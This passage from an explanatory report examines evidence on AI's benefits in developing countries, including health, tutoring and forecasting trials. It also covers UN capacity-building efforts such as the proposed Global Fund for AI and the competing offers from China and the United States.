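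AI is also spreading unusually fast. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Poorer countries may also be able to skip a stage of development, for instance by advising farmers by phone without first training an adviser for every village. But most of these services need electricity and a phone signal, and low-income countries still account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use.

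The mix of jobs in developing countries is less of a disadvantage than the forecasts might suggest. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could make people meaningfully more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. It also estimates that only 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. If these estimates are right, developing countries could get much of the benefit with less of the disruption, but this depends mainly on whether they use AI as much as high-income countries do.

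There is also good evidence that AI can help weaker workers most. In some occupations, less experienced workers gain more than experts. Customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 percent more productive on average with an AI assistant. In another study, an AI navigation system narrowed the productivity gap between high- and low-skilled taxi drivers by 14 percent.

Gaps can narrow this way within a task and still widen between firms and countries. In a hypothetical call centre, half the agents are experts who handle ten calls an hour and half are beginners who handle six. AI raises the beginners to nine and doesn't change the experts' rate. The gap between colleagues falls from four calls to one, and the average rises from 8 to 9.5. A call centre in another country has no AI, and its average stays at four. The first centre used to be twice as productive as the second and is now about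 2.4 times as productive. Its beginners may not keep the gain, because the owner could hire fewer agents or pay less for experience, which now matters less.

Even equal access to AI may not help everyone equally. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, giving a randomly chosen group an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing poorly before the experiment by nearly 10 percent, and may have raised that of stronger businesses by over 15 percent. The difference between the two groups is better established than the benefit to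 the stronger group.

The weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they carried out. According to the World Bank, the weaker ones more often followed generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the stronger ones pressed the adviser for something more specific. This seriously weakens the idea that AI can replace scarce expertise, since people needed some expertise to use it well.

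People may be able to learn that skill. In a study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, telling founders about other firms' successful uses of AI raised adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled revenue. But start-up founders in a business-support programme are probably better prepared than the average Kenyan shopkeeper, and the study did not include low-income countries.

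## What has been tried to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries?

Many governments, charities and companies run AI projects in developing countries, but most publish only how many people have used their tools. To learn whether a tool made its users healthier, better educated or richer, researchers have to compare them with similar people who went without it. Few projects have made that comparison.

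### Eye screening and clinical advice

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which timely treatment can often prevent. India has too few eye specialists to examine everyone with diabetes. Google developed an AI system that checks photographs of the retina and flags people who should see a specialist, and clinics in India have used it to screen more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's results with specialists' assessments of the photographs for 4,537 of these people. The system had flagged 97.0 percent of those with severe disease and cleared 96.4 percent of those without it.

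If 500 of every 10,000 people screened have severe disease, the system would find 485 of them and miss 15 at these rates. It would also send 342 people to a specialist unnecessarily, which is tolerable if the specialists have time to see them. The study measured accuracy and did not track how many patients kept their sight.

That depends on whether people with damaged eyes reach a clinic and get treated. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, published by Mathenge and colleagues in 2022, some patients got an AI result on the spot, while others waited several days for a human grader's report. Of the 275 people who needed a referral, 51.5 percent of those with the immediate result went to the eye clinic, compared with 39.6 percent of those who had to wait. If patients in India attended at the higher Rwandan rate, only about half of those with severe disease would reach a specialist, even with a system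 that finds 97 percent of severe cases.

In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health tested an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a likely serious mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the test, which covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with some clinicians randomly assigned the assistant. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

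Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Among those whose clinician had the assistant, 3.8 percent later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so a study would need to be very large to detect an effect on health. The doctors also judged care from written notes, which the assistant may have improved more than the care itself. OpenAI, which took part in the study, had an interest in a good result.

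Penda already had electronic records and trained clinicians, but it still had to work hard to get them to use the assistant properly. Early in the test, clinicians often left red signals unresolved, so managers appointed colleagues to promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they used it. A clinic with paper records and nobody to promote the tool or give feedback would probably benefit much less from the same software.

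### Tutoring and weather forecasts

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank trial in Nigeria that measured learning directly. Secondary school students in Benin City attended after-school sessions for six weeks, using a chatbot based on GPT-4 to practise English under a teacher's guidance. The researchers chose the participants at random from the students who wanted to take part. Afterwards, participants scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those not chosen, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile.

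The Bank compared the programme's effect on learning to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. Students in many poor school systems learn very little in an ordinary year, so the effect is smaller than this comparison suggests. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra time with a teacher. It also didn't show whether the gains lasted. Girls gained most, as did students who started with better marks. The larger gains among stronger students resemble the results for Kenyan entrepreneurs, where an AI adviser seemed to help stronger businesses and harmed weaker ones.

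Among the uses of AI in farming, weather forecasting has the best evidence, though it is indirect. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, but that number doesn't measure the effect on harvests. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got better news than expected spent more on their crops.

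The forecast in the trial did not come from the AI system the ministry used a year later. The trial therefore shows that farmers act on a forecast they trust, but it does not show how much the AI version raised their incomes. To act on a favourable forecast, farmers also need spare land and money for seed and fertiliser, which the poorest often lack.

All these projects relied on people and institutions already in place. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made the same point when the UN presented the first report of its scientific panel on AI: "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

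### Resolutions and forums at the UN

Since 2024 the UN has tried to help more countries build those foundations, which it calls capacity-building. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI that year. The first, 78/265, which the United States led in March, called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and for all nations to be able to benefit. The second, 78/311, which China led in July, called for more international cooperation on capacity-building. China's ambassador said his country proposed it because the AI gap between developed and developing countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, and neither is binding, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reported.

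The Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024, went further by calling for a new scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. It also asked the Secretary-General to propose "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. In August 2025, resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel writes an annual report on the evidence and can add shorter briefs. The Dialogue is a forum where all member states discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the two bodies, neither can regulate or enforce anything. Governments are free to ignore the Panel's findings, and companies don't have to give it data.

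The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The American vote could not stop the Panel, but the United States has most of the world's AI compute and many of the leading AI companies, so it can make the Panel's work less useful by ignoring it.

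The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its agenda included AI divides, risks and human oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), and the Panel presented its first report there. The next session is due in New York in 2027. For a small country, the main benefit so far is taking part in a discussion it would otherwise miss, and it also gets a free assessment of the evidence, which it could not easily produce itself.

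In November a UN committee split much more evenly over a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI, which passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* reported. The United States and Japan voted against it. The European Union also objected, saying the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

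### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General set out a plan for a Global Fund for AI in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). The Fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on countries in the lowest of five tiers of AI development, where internet connections and electricity are unreliable, few people have AI skills and private investors see little prospect of a return. Over two to four years, it would try to bring a group of these countries up to a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, and help them adopt national AI strategies and take part in international cooperation. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

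The sums are small for such a broad task. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. Split equally among them, $3 billion would be about $33 million each, or roughly $8 million a year over four years. That could pay for training, datasets and some rented computing, but not for building a frontier model. The Fund could give each country more only by leaving some out.

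Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. The report also suggests several less usual sources:

- technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions
- cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar donations
- donors could pledge money over many years, and the Fund could borrow against the pledges by selling bonds
- creditors could cancel a country's debts if it spent the equivalent amount on AI capacity

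To raise $3 billion in one year, companies would have to apply the platform donation to transactions worth $6 trillion at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one. Bonds would mainly make money available sooner, since donors would still have to pay what they had pledged.

The IEEE committee had suggested both taxation and donations in 2016, without saying who would collect or spend the money. The UN plan provides much of that detail, describing independent experts to assess projects, yearly public reports on the results, and a steering committee that includes donors and recipients. But it rules out taxation, since the UN report describes the platform contribution as "donation-based rather than taxation-based". One of the plan's models is compulsory, however. Governments such as France's require passengers to pay an airline ticket charge, which has raised more than $2.5 billion for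 the global health agency Unitaid since 2006.

The UN has been slow to turn the plan into a fund. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the target was $3 billion, less than one percent of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he still said he would present recommendations soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By early December, no government or company appears to have announced a pledge to the Fund or paid into it. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will have to raise the money.

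A network of training and research centres has made more progress, perhaps because it requires less from donors. Governments nominate existing institutions, which share courses and expertise with other countries. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Rwanda were among the first 14 countries to do so, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, and the number had passed 20 by July 2026. These counts don't show how many people the centres have trained or what those people went on to do.

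### Investing in data

In November 2026 the Panel published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. It found that they can do so without developing frontier models, by using existing systems, adapting open-weight models or building small models for particular tasks, and that the choice should depend on the problem a country wants to solve and its resources. The Panel considered the economy-wide benefits of frontier models still uncertain, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Task-specific AI, however, had already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, UNIN.

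The Panel also found that data, and the rules for managing it, have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. Chips become outdated within a few years and newer models replace older ones, but a well-made collection of medical questions and answers in Hausa or Amharic can help adapt one model this year and test a different one in five years. Hospitals, companies and universities can all use the same collection. This wide use may also explain the low investment, since a company that pays for data everyone can use captures only part of the benefit. Public money and donations are therefore well suited to funding such data.

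The advice is sensible for a country with a few million dollars to spend, and the country can keep its local data when it changes supplier. But it will usually still depend on others for the base model and the chips, and data it publishes freely may help foreign companies more than local ones. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), from the South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, argues that large AI companies already take data from these countries and keep most of the value. It recommends that the Panel estimate what this data is worth and examine how the countries it comes from could keep more of that value.

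Compute got more attention at a summit in Barbados later that month. Participants proposed that countries share regional pools of chips so that each has a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Sharing would help keep expensive chips in use, which one small country might struggle to do alone. The countries would still have to agree on who hosts the pool, who pays for electricity and whose work goes first.

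The Bridgetown AI summit was mainly about safety, which also requires capacity. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to a World Bank figure in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A poor country that adopts AI quickly may therefore struggle to respond when something goes wrong. The summit called for more investment in the Global South, but the organisers had not planned to negotiate any commitments.

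### Offers from China and the United States

Outside the UN, China and the United States also offer AI to developing countries. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It launched a year later with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). That is about 15 percent of the UN's membership, but signatures don't show how much money, training or computing power members will get. China's open-weight models are a more tangible offer.

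The American approach has become more commercial since 2024. That September, the State Department and eight technology companies announced a partnership worth more than $100 million to give developing countries access to models and computing, train people and expand local datasets. In a July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, President Donald Trump asked groups of companies to put together complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and promised government help with financing exports.

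A complete package could suit a ministry that has few engineers and wants a working service quickly, but replacing any one part later may be difficult. The US government also showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from a model within hours. Chinese open-weight models carry less of that risk once downloaded, but the ministry must find its own engineers and computers or hire a supplier, which may also be Chinese.

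Both countries are acting partly out of self-interest, since they gain customers and influence over technical standards. Competition between them may get developing countries better terms, but it also makes a common programme harder to agree on. At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reported. These objections are to international control of AI, so they don't rule out paying for training or datasets. But they make the United States an unlikely early donor to a UN fund.

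### Voluntary money, duplication and dependence

Critics of voluntary funding can point to the empty Global Fund for AI. Donors can give nothing, or stop when their budgets get tight, and a country can't plan a data centre or a five-year training programme around money that may not arrive. Supporters can reply that voluntary funding has worked on a far larger scale in health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, an average of nearly $3 billion a year. That fund relied on rich governments willing to keep paying, above all the United States, and it could count the people it treated. AI capacity is harder to measure and has no comparable group of donors yet.

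The UN's 2025 report acknowledged the risk of duplication, warning of competing funds, repeated administration and pilots that never grow into lasting services. It also noted that several announced funds had no clear source of money. In early 2025, for example, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, twenty times the UN's target. The UN proposes a platform where funders would share their plans and agree on common measures of success. This would cost little and might prevent some waste, but it could not stop two funders from paying for the same thing, because each would still make its own decisions.

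The number of forums causes a similar problem. Each new one needs diplomats and specialists, and small countries have few to send. Russia said its November draft would not create duplicate processes. Supporters of a larger UN role can argue that one forum open to everyone is easier for poor countries than many smaller ones, but this argument holds only if the UN forum replaces some of the others, which it has not done so far.

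Aid can also create new dependence on the donor. The UN report suggests that companies could provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Free computing credits, for example, help a university until they run out, but by then its staff may have built all their work on one company's system. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

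The UN replies that recipients would request help in line with their own strategies and would be represented on the Fund's steering committee. That is a reasonable safeguard for countries that have a strategy and people who can judge an offer, but most of the Fund's intended recipients have neither. Donors could reduce the risk by paying for things that remain useful whichever supplier a country chooses, such as datasets, local tests and trained staff. For a country without AI of its own, even a service that leaves it dependent may be better than none, if it can afford to keep the service going after the donor leaves.
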